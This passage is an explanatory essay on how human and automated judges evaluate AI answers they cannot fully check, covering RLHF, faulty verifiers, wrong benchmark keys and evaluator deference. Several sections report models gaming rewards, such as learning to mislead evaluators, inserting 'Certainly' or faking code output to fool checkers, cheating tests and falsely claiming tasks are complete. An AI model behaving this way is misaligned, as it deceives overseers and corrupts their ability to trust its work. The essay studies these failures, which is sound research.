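# Judging AI answers that human evaluators cannot check

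## How human judgement trains a model, and where it can fail

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, after which it can continue almost any document, good or bad, with more of the same. They then train it to give answers that people would want, and much of this second round relies on human judgement. People read the model's answers and say which are better, and the developers adjust the model to produce more like those.

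Training a model on human judgement works as long as the evaluators, the people who judge its answers, can tell which answers are better. On hard questions they often cannot. An evaluator may approve a proof with a gap in its ninth step, or advice whose results will take ten years to appear, because it reads well. The feedback ought to reward a target property, such as truth, but training pushes the model towards answers that evaluators approve, whether or not they are good. The model reaches the target only to the extent that the approved answers have that property.

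### From verdicts to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces something and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time. The hard part is getting the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used Atari games and simulated robots to study how to teach behaviour for which nobody had a good scoring formula, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough for the backflip. The method was meant for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour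 without being able to demonstrate it. A backflip is close to ideal because anyone can see whether the figure lands on its feet. Much of the trouble with harder tasks is that people may not be able to recognise good behaviour when they see it.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, carried the method over to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then became evaluators. For each prompt they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. From these pairs the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and gives a single number $r(x,y)$. The fitting rule treats the difference between two numbers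 as a prediction of the evaluator's choice:

$$P(\text{evaluator prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first answer scores one point higher, and to 95% if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts $r$ to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible.

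In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score higher. No human reads these answers. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model drifted far from its starting point, because a model trained too hard to raise a learned score ends up exploiting the score's mistakes.

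Evaluators preferred the trained model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the trained models also made up information less often, in 21% of answers against 41% for GPT-3. But on these tasks, evaluators can check the answer against the source text.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. The evaluators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward model predicted the choices of evaluators whose judgements it had not been trained on nearly as often, 69.6% of the time. Neither figure measures how often the evaluators were right, since two people with the same misconception will agree on a wrong answer. The 2017 version allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random, which covers lapses of attention but not a mistake that most people make in the same direction. Casper,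 Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard careless errors as tractable. The deeper difficulty is that when a reward model is fitted to approval, the policy (the model in training) can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good.

### Rewards that a program computes

For some tasks, developers can use a program instead of a human evaluator. With a verifiable reward, the program compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. In a common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely,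 with a smaller adjustment for each failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no training signal.

Verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer against an answer key or a test, take little effort to compute. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found many errors in these rewards, which many researchers had thought nearly impossible to game. Programs that check mathematical answers mostly fail by rejecting correct ones in an unexpected format, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". Test suites for code more often fail by accepting incorrect programs. When researchers expanded the tests in one popular benchmark 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%. A correct final number also earns full reward even if the reasoning that led to it was nonsense. Most questions that people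 ask have no answer key or test, so verifiable rewards can't be used for them.

### Three scores that ought to agree

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three scores that are easy to confuse. The first is the verdict developers want, roughly that of experts with unlimited time. The second is the verdict evaluators give in practice, under time limits. The third is the automatic score used in training, usually a reward model's prediction of the second. Developers need the third because the first is too expensive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long research agenda from Google DeepMind, accepts the same trade-off for future systems because careful oversight of every action would cost too much, even though the cheaper AI judges that replace it will be less accurate.

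Suppose the task is to write a small program that decides whether a year is a leap year. Program A is short and has a helpful comment, but it only tests whether the year divides by four. Program B applies the full rule, under which century years count only if they divide by 400, but packs it into one dense line with no explanation. An expert with time rejects A and accepts B, because A gets 1900 and 2100 wrong. A hurried evaluator tries last year and this year, sees correct results from both programs, and accepts both. The reward model has learned from thousands of earlier verdicts that evaluators like commented code, so it scores A well above B. Training then favours programs like A despite the error.

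Wen and colleagues measured this by scoring a model's programs in three ways. The first score was whether a program passed every test in a benchmark, 34 tests on average. The second was the verdict of engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The third, used for training, was a rough substitute for those verdicts. It used only the two easiest benchmark tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written just two or three simple tests each. This training score correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators correlated with each other (0.63), while the full set of tests correlated at only 0.49. The training score therefore predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than correctness did, and training on it raised approval while barely changing correctness.

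### False acceptance and false rejection

To measure how often evaluators err, researchers compare evaluators' verdicts with a reference verdict called the gold label. In practice, the gold label stands in for the first score, but it can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that about 20% of the labels in one widely used set of graded mathematical reasoning steps are wrong. Researchers use gold labels to count two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the evaluator (or the checking program) judges right, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers judged right. A false rejection is a right answer judged wrong.

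On paper the two do equal damage. Write $a$ for the false acceptance rate and $b$ for the false rejection rate. A right answer earns the reward with probability $1-b$ and a wrong one with probability $a$, so the average advantage of being right is

$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the advantage is 0.6 of what a perfect judge would give, and learning slows accordingly. If the advantage is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. The errors are interchangeable in this formula, which applies only if they occur at random, regardless of what the answer looks like.

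Real errors usually follow a pattern, and then wrong rejections and wrong acceptances affect training differently. If a judge wrongly rejects right answers of a certain form, the model can learn to avoid that form, and the answers that still earn the reward are right. But the model can also learn to produce a form that the judge wrongly accepts, which may be much easier than being right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums with long decimals, where they could add faults to an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models switched format and ended up about as accurate as models trained with a faultless checker. When it accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about the fiftieth training step, and progress stalled.

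Gupta and Joshi report that the model's final accuracy was 85.6% when the checker had no fault, 64.3% when it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when it accepted any answer containing "python". With the "Certainly" fault, the model put that word in front of mostly sound working. With the "python" fault, it wrote imitation computer code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues stress that collapse can follow even when false acceptances are very rare at the start, so a low error rate measured before training is weak reassurance. The tendency of training to find whatever raises the score, including errors that the judge misses, is called optimisation pressure.

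The evidence does not show that every false acceptance is worse than every false rejection. In a programming experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a judge that let more wrong code through gave poorer training rewards. The experiment had only one training run per judge, however, and the paper does not conclude that false acceptances are intrinsically more harmful. Gupta and Joshi also describe cases where faulty tests inflated the training score and left accuracy on new problems unchanged. The harm depends on whether the model can find the fault in the judging and reproduce it. A model seems likely to be able to do this with human evaluators, though these experiments used programs as judges. Wen and colleagues list earlier findings that people tend to approve assertive, long or flattering answers, which a language model can easily produce.

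### Four answers to judge

How much an evaluator can see varies a good deal from one kind of answer to another.

An evaluator with enough skill and time could check every step of a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, but a quick reading will not reveal whether "it follows easily" covers a true step or a false one. An answer key does not help, because the conclusion is already known. Software such as Lean can check a proof mechanically once someone has translated it into a formal language. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that this check confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and the translation may have changed the problem.

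The leap-year program shows why a rare fault is hard to find. An evaluator can run the code on any input they think of, but the fault appears only on inputs they did not think of. Program A is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so testing it on years in one's own lifetime would never expose the fault. An automatic test suite that omits the same inputs misses the fault on every attempt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) argues that a real suite's wrong acceptances belong to particular tasks and persist throughout training, in contrast to studies that model a checker's errors as random and independent on each attempt.

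Suppose a model recommends that a healthy fifty-year-old with raised cholesterol start a daily statin. The evaluator can check whether the advice fits current guidelines and whether the explanation makes sense, but can't see the result, which is years away. This makes even the first of the three scores hard to determine, since experts with unlimited time to read the answer would still have to wait for the patient's outcome. Even that outcome is weak evidence, because a patient who never has a heart attack might not have had one without the statin either. Only comparisons across many patients can show whether the statin helps, so the gold label for a single answer has to rely on them.

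A research proposal is even harder to judge. An evaluator can judge whether the question is clear, whether the author knows the earlier work, and whether the plan is feasible. But no one knows whether the idea will pay off, and a funder learns the outcomes only of the projects that go ahead. Experts may also disagree about what makes a proposal good, so this is a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for success.

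### How the problem came into view

Researchers first described the difficulty mainly as a shortage of time for checking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. Its makers want the user to be happy with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the robot learns from quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, which it can satisfy by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight and suggests combining a few long inspections with many of these quicker signals. In this version of the problem, the user can always find out the truth by inspecting for long enough.

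Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, dropped that assumption. They sorted tasks by where the training signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car is driving well. They described other tasks, such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy, as "beyond human scale", because no single person can understand enough of the situation to judge. A model could in principle learn from the eventual results, but only very slowly, as with the statin. They warned that a model trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might learn to keep up fraudulent appearances, and proposed building a training signal for such tasks from smaller questions that people can answer.

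By 2021, the gap in knowledge between models and the people training them had become a practical problem. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) notes that GPT-3 had absorbed a vast amount of information about symptoms and remedies, and could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated those strangers. Trainers with less medical knowledge than the model may struggle to draw out its best advice, or even to tell whether they have it. Superior ability alone does not create this problem. Cotra's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose moves top players probably could not reliably recognise as good. Its training did not depend on human approval because the rules of Go determine who wins.

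In a second essay, a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, Cotra compared the human trainer to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can ask each candidate to explain their strategy and pick the explanation that makes most sense, but a terrible strategy may sound best to an eight-year-old. Cotra's first essay had also proposed a way to study the problem before it became acute, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than one group of people and less than another, have the less knowledgeable group supervise the model, and see whether that group can match the experts' judgements. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into an experimental design in which the experts take no part until the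 end, when they evaluate the result.

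## What "good" can mean without an answer key

Sandwiching experiments assume that the experts are right. That is reasonable for a medical exam question, but it may not be for a research proposal, where there is no answer key to check the experts against. Developers then have to decide what "good" should mean, and their options depend on why there is no key.

### Why there may be no key

Some questions have a definite answer that is hard to find. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions for AI models. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Few people know, but an anatomist with a specimen could presumably settle it. Whether the ninth step of a proof follows from the earlier ones also has a definite answer, and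 a more careful reader is more likely to notice a gap.

On other questions, competent people disagree and may keep disagreeing even after careful study. Two reviewers may understand a research proposal equally well and still rank it differently, because one prefers a small chance of a breakthrough and the other prefers a modest result that is almost certain.

A question can also be too vague to have an answer. "Should I take a statin?" has no right answer until the person adds their age, cholesterol level and medical history. Two doctors who reply differently may be imagining different patients, in which case a more specific question would end their disagreement.

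All of these can appear in the data as a mismatch between the model's answer and the recorded one. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a study of software that compares models' answers with stored ones, examined by hand 80 cases in which the software's verdict differed from the benchmark's. The researchers classed some as real mistakes by the software, and only those call for a better checker. They put the rest down to ambiguous or underspecified reference answers, questions with several valid answers, and reference answers or labels that were probably wrong.

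### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 backflip experiment, distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in a November 2024 essay on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) builds on this distinction and treats the two kinds as ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success. People can verify the result, and experts reliably agree on which answers are correct. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

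On a hard-to-supervise task, people make systematic errors when they judge the output. Collecting more verdicts and taking the majority helps against random errors, but not when most evaluators err in the same direction.

A task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an image contains a bus. It is hard to write down exactly which arrangements of pixels count as a bus, but almost anyone can tell by looking. They put writing in the same group, because people give reliable feedback on it even though they can't fully specify what makes prose good. Working out what a research paper implies is also fuzzy, but people's judgement of it is much less reliable.

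Crisp tasks can be hard to supervise too, at least for some evaluators, although Bowkis and colleagues apply that label to fuzzy tasks. The leap-year program either follows the calendar rule or it doesn't, yet hurried evaluators accept the faulty version.

Few tasks have clear right and wrong answers in every part. Code for an experiment may run correctly while its author makes debatable choices about what to measure and which odd results to mention. For such work, *Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes human grading as one gold standard. For instance, a software project's maintainers could say whether they would accept a change that an AI model wrote. The post also argues that benchmarks overstate what models can do because they over-represent tasks on which developers can easily measure and improve performance. Its only support for this is the anecdotal observation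 that models seem to do worse when people grade them by hand.

Leike, who works at Anthropic, reported in a 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite focusing on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks his team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason don't improve its judgments on them. If he is right, researchers may be labelling the fuzzy tasks that people can judge at a glance, which need the least help.

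### Five candidate targets

A developer without a trusted answer key could try to reward at least five things. The table applies each to the proof, the leap-year program, the advice to take a statin and the research proposal.

| Target | Proof | Leap-year program | Statin advice | Research proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Someone finds a counterexample, or nobody does | The program meets the year 2100 | The patient has a heart attack, or doesn't | The project produces a discovery, or doesn't |
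| Stored reference answer | An earlier proof, which a valid new proof need not resemble | A list of years with the right result for each | The current guideline | None |
| Expert consensus | Specialists accept the argument | Programmers agree that the code follows the rule | Cardiologists agree on the treatment | A panel gives similar scores, if it can |
| Ideal verdict | An expert has checked every step | An expert has considered every kind of year | An expert has weighed all the trial evidence | An expert has studied the field and questioned the applicants |
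| Present approval | The argument reads well | The code works for this year and last | The explanation makes sense | The idea sounds exciting and feasible |

**Later outcome** means what happens after someone acts on the answer. It is an attractive target because a persuasive style cannot change it. Its main weakness is delay, which for some tasks is also dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with AI agents that help assess whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. If the assessment is too optimistic, the developers may find out only after they have released the system. In physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, repeated experiments have corrected many errors of judgement, but Bowkis and colleagues consider this process less effective in fields such as psychology. To avoid the wait, they suggest testing models on research projects completed after the models' training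 data ends, so that the researchers already know the results but the models don't.

**A stored reference answer** is one written in advance, such as an answer key. The target is then whatever its author wrote, including any mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found wrong keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam. One key listed simple random sampling and stratified sampling in the wrong order. The same check found no wrong keys in the introductory college and doctoral exams.

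**Expert consensus** is a verdict that qualified people agree on. To define it precisely, a developer must specify who counts as qualified, how many must agree, and whether they may discuss the answer first. These choices affect the result. Suppose three reviewers each independently object to a sound answer 5% of the time. The panel will reject about 14% of sound answers if one objection is enough, but less than 1% if two are required. On some proposals, a panel won't agree under any reasonable rule, so there is no consensus to reward.

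Consensus can also be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, although they lacked evidence for it. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A model rewarded in the 1870s for agreeing with leading physicists would have learned to defend the aether.

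**The ideal verdict** is the one an expert would reach with unlimited time and all the help they wanted. Nobody can observe it, but researchers can approximate it when real experts already judge the task well. The approximation fails when the task is too hard for experts too. Unlimited time also can't supply missing evidence, as in the statin example.

There may also be more than one ideal verdict. In an online exchange about human values, a reader of a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues pointed out that people's conclusions change with what they read and how someone frames the arguments. Two experts who each spent ten years studying a research proposal might read different things and disagree more than when they started. A developer therefore has to specify which expert's verdict to aim for and what help that expert would have, or accept a range of verdicts.

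**Present approval** is what an evaluator says about the answer now. Developers can always get it, and standard RLHF rewards it. It fails as a standard when a model can look successful more easily than it can succeed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Impossible tasks make this easy to test, because any apparent success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

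### Wrong reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how an answer key can be wrong even when experts wrote it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors built the exam because models had begun to score over 90% on older benchmarks. A $500,000 prize pool helped attract questions. Contributors had to supply a short answer and a detailed solution for each question, and they tested it on several leading models before submitting it. Questions that the models answered correctly were rejected. Reviewers with graduate degrees then judged the rest, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

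This filter, which keeps questions that models fail, favours questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. Suppose 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and the models never gave the same wrong answer. All 3,500 would have passed and made up 27% of the questions sent to reviewers. The 5% is invented, and reviewers presumably removed some of the errors, but the example shows how the filter can turn a small error rate into a large one.

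In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory that develops AI for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 questions without images. An AI agent called Crow searched the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, and independent specialists also took part. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on how one read the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of contradicted answers slightly lower and reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, "HLE Bio/Chem Gold".

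The exam's makers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Before release, they recruited students from leading US universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full, and after the first round they removed or revised questions with similar problems. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the final public set. After FutureHouse's criticism, several experts reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset and found disagreement on about 18%. Counting every question that at least one expert disputed raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. The makers concluded that such audits need several reviewers and a chance for the question's author to respond. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed.

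They also argued that some auditors had misunderstood the questions. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options offered, and an auditor who searches the literature for the best answer overall can miss that. Other questions draw on contributors' laboratory experience, which outsiders often can't verify from published work. This reliance on experience explains some of the disagreement, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of every answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", because other people have to take an answer on trust if it rests on one contributor's unpublished experience.

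Even the makers' lower figure, 18%, is high for an answer key. If 18% of the answers in a subject's key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 82%, and a model that had learned the mistakes would score higher. But the 18% counts expert disagreements, so it can include correct answers that an expert disputed.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the question, final answer and worked solution separately for every item in the exam. Outside specialists reviewed each part, leading models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain. The revised and uncertain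 questions make up 73% of the exam, but this is not its error rate, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and an uncertain answer may be right.

One correction concerned a method for speeding up language models. A draft model proposes the next word, and a target model accepts it with probability

$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right),$$

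where the two $P$s are the probabilities that the models give to that word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The original key put it below 1, because the hardware carries out the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. They classed the old key as an error, but an engineer might defend it as a description of a real machine. A question that mentioned whether it meant the algorithm or the machine would have left less to argue about.

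The kind of fault varied by subject. Among the questions that had failed the first check, 37% of the mathematics answers were definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not decide about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. Some of this difference arises because Zhai and colleagues deliberately put questions from subjects where answers are hard to verify in the uncertain group.

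On the corrected exam, models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. Zhai and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that errors in the original exam had lowered scores, which is probably true. The improvement is weaker evidence that each new answer is right, because models helped with the checking, and a correction that changed the answer key to match the models' usual answer would raise scores even if that answer were wrong.

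The exam's makers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will regularly update in response to criticism and extend with new questions. The reference answer then becomes a record of where a debate among experts currently stands, so the target is close to expert consensus.

### The case for agreement, and shared error

For the hardest tasks, one can argue that agreement among people is the only usable target:

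1. A target is usable only if developers can find out the verdict in time to train or test a model.
2. On the hardest tasks, outcomes come too late and nobody can observe the ideal verdict.
3. A stored answer to such a task is only somebody's earlier verdict.
4. One person's approval includes that person's own mistakes, and comparing several people's verdicts can expose them.

That leaves only agreement. The fourth premise has some mathematical support. If fifteen experts each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 95% of the time.

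The argument is strongest on questions about what people value. Bridgers and colleagues argue that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. If no human would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action is not in line with human values. They accept that people misjudge their own values when rushed or badly informed, so they propose deliberation, people from varied backgrounds and AI assistance. Their claim makes human endorsement necessary, but not enough to make an action good. It also doesn't apply to facts, since endorsing the aether theory could not make it true.

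The reader who criticised Bridgers and colleagues doubted that better conditions would make people consistent. He wanted AI systems to learn an account of human values that allows for disagreement, and suggested that a sufficiently capable system could predict a human committee's decision without the committee having to meet. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate. Somebody would have to compare it with what people say, so the proposal reduces the need for human verdicts but doesn't remove it.

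A more damaging objection concerns the fourth premise. Comparison exposes a mistake only if other people don't make it too, and someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell shared error from shared knowledge. Suppose ten experts answer yes-or-no questions. On one question in ten, a mistake in their common training leads all of them to the wrong answer. On the rest, each is independently right 90% of the time. Each expert is then right 81% of the time overall. An observer who knew only this figure, and assumed independent errors, would put the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong at about one in two million. The actual chance is about one in four, because the shared mistake always produces a unanimous verdict, while on the other questions all ten experts are right only about a third of the time. A majority vote is wrong less often, but adding experts can't bring its error rate below one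 in ten.

The wrong keys in the high-school exam were found because the models' answers differed from them. If the models had made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the exam, nobody would have flagged those questions. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared mistakes to be a bigger problem in AI-generated research than in human research, because copies of a model share training data and internal parameters. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argues that science is trustworthy mainly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and less because individual scientists have good judgement. Replacing many groups with one model, or a few closely related ones, would remove much of that protection.

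The objection does not supply a better target, so the first three premises still stand. It does change the role of agreement, which becomes evidence about whether an answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how the people came to agree. Agreement among ten specialists who learned from the same textbook may be little better evidence than one specialist's verdict, and weaker than agreement between two who used different methods. Developers can sometimes measure how much a panel's errors overlap by giving it questions with known answers and counting how often its members make the same mistake. They then have to assume that the pattern also holds on questions where no one knows the answer.

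## Why evaluators accept plausible wrong answers

Experts who share a mistake will approve the same wrong answer, as will a lone evaluator who cannot check it. An answer is correct if it fits the facts or, for a program, does what the task requires. It is plausible if an evaluator with a certain amount of knowledge and time would accept it, so plausibility also depends on who reads the answer. The faulty leap-year program, for example, is plausible to a hurried evaluator but not to an expert.

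An answer with a list of references, for example, looks well sourced whether or not the references exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that somebody has to look them up to tell the difference, and that developers who collect evaluators' preferences skip this step because it is expensive. An invented reference can then earn as much reward as a real one.

Evaluators accept wrong answers partly because they have limits, such as too little knowledge or time, and partly because training can teach a model to exploit those limits.

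### Approval can rise without any gain in correctness

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators accept 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they accept 54 correct ones and 16 wrong ones. The approval rate is 70%, and 77% of the approved answers are correct. Then suppose further training leads evaluators to accept 70% of the wrong answers, while the share of correct answers stays the same. Evaluators accept the same 54 correct answers but 28 wrong ones. The approval rate rises to 82%, but only 66% of the approved answers are correct.

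With $p$ for the share of correct answers, and $a$ and $b$ for the rates of false acceptance and false rejection as before,

$$\text{approval} = p(1-b) + (1-p)a, \qquad \text{share of approved answers that are right} = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}.$$

A developer who sees only the approval rate can mistake a rise in approval for a rise in correctness. Suppose approval rises from 70% to 82% while correctness stays at 60%. If she assumes that evaluators still accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, she will conclude that correctness has risen to 84%. To detect the error, she needs gold labels for at least a sample of the answers, and hard tasks often have none.

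### Missing knowledge and too little time

Sandwiching, Cotra's design in which non-experts supervise a model and experts grade the result, lets researchers study these limits on tasks that have gold labels. The non-experts may use any method except consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. In Cotra's medical example, people with no clinical training would try to make a language model give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical journal. The non-experts stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. After the experts grade the result, the researchers improve the method and start again. The researchers want a method so reliable that the experts find nothing to correct, because nobody will be able to do the final grading for a model that outperforms every expert.

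Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Their participants could question a model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task used multiple-choice questions from practice exams, and many of the questions required specialist knowledge. The other used questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and another 100 without it.

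| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows shows roughly how much each limit lowers scores. It is about 33 percentage points on the exam questions, where participants lack specialist knowledge, and about 45 on the stories, where they lack time, although the estimates in the bottom row come from other people. Individuals also varied widely. One participant scored 84% on the exam questions without help, and another read fast enough to score 89% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results because sandwiching requires people who lack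 something the model can supply. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where the model is no help.

People working with the model did better than either alone, scoring about ten points above the model's best result. Participants said they asked for single facts before asking for an overall answer, restarted the conversation to see whether the assistant would repeat itself, and learned to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

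Participants' confidence grew faster than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it. The four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but it was right on 81% of them. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept confident-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to doubt them.

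### Judging the model or deferring to it

The ten-point gain may not mean that non-experts can tell when a model is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reexamines the data and proposes a less encouraging explanation. If cross-examination had exposed the model's errors, longer conversations might be expected to end in better answers, but on the exam questions they ended in worse ones. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who restarted the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

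Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and took the model's word on the others. Some rough arithmetic shows how far this could go. Assume that people either know an answer or guess among four options. An unaided score of 57% then means that they know about 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, their score becomes

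$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75,$$

which is what Bowman and colleagues observed. The close match is partly luck, because people often half-know an answer and the model probably does worse on the questions that people find hard. But it shows that the gain does not require anyone to have spotted a single error in the model's reasoning.

Conversation length is weaker evidence. People ask more about questions they find difficult, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if every extra message helped. The explanation also fits the reading task less well. In that task, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and success, and the same arithmetic predicts 72%, while participants reached 77%. Perhaps the difference comes from the quotations, which participants could check against the story.

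Evaluators can rely on their own knowledge where they have it and defer to the model on the rest, but this works only while they know things the model doesn't. If the model knows everything they know, they end up accepting every answer.

### Deference and confirmation bias

An evaluator who has just read a confident answer from a usually reliable model is susceptible to two biases that make deference more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to look for and give more weight to information that fits what one already believes.

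Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions chosen so that participants would rarely know the answer. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They guessed, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The instructions included the techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful. Each person's four questions included exactly three that the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

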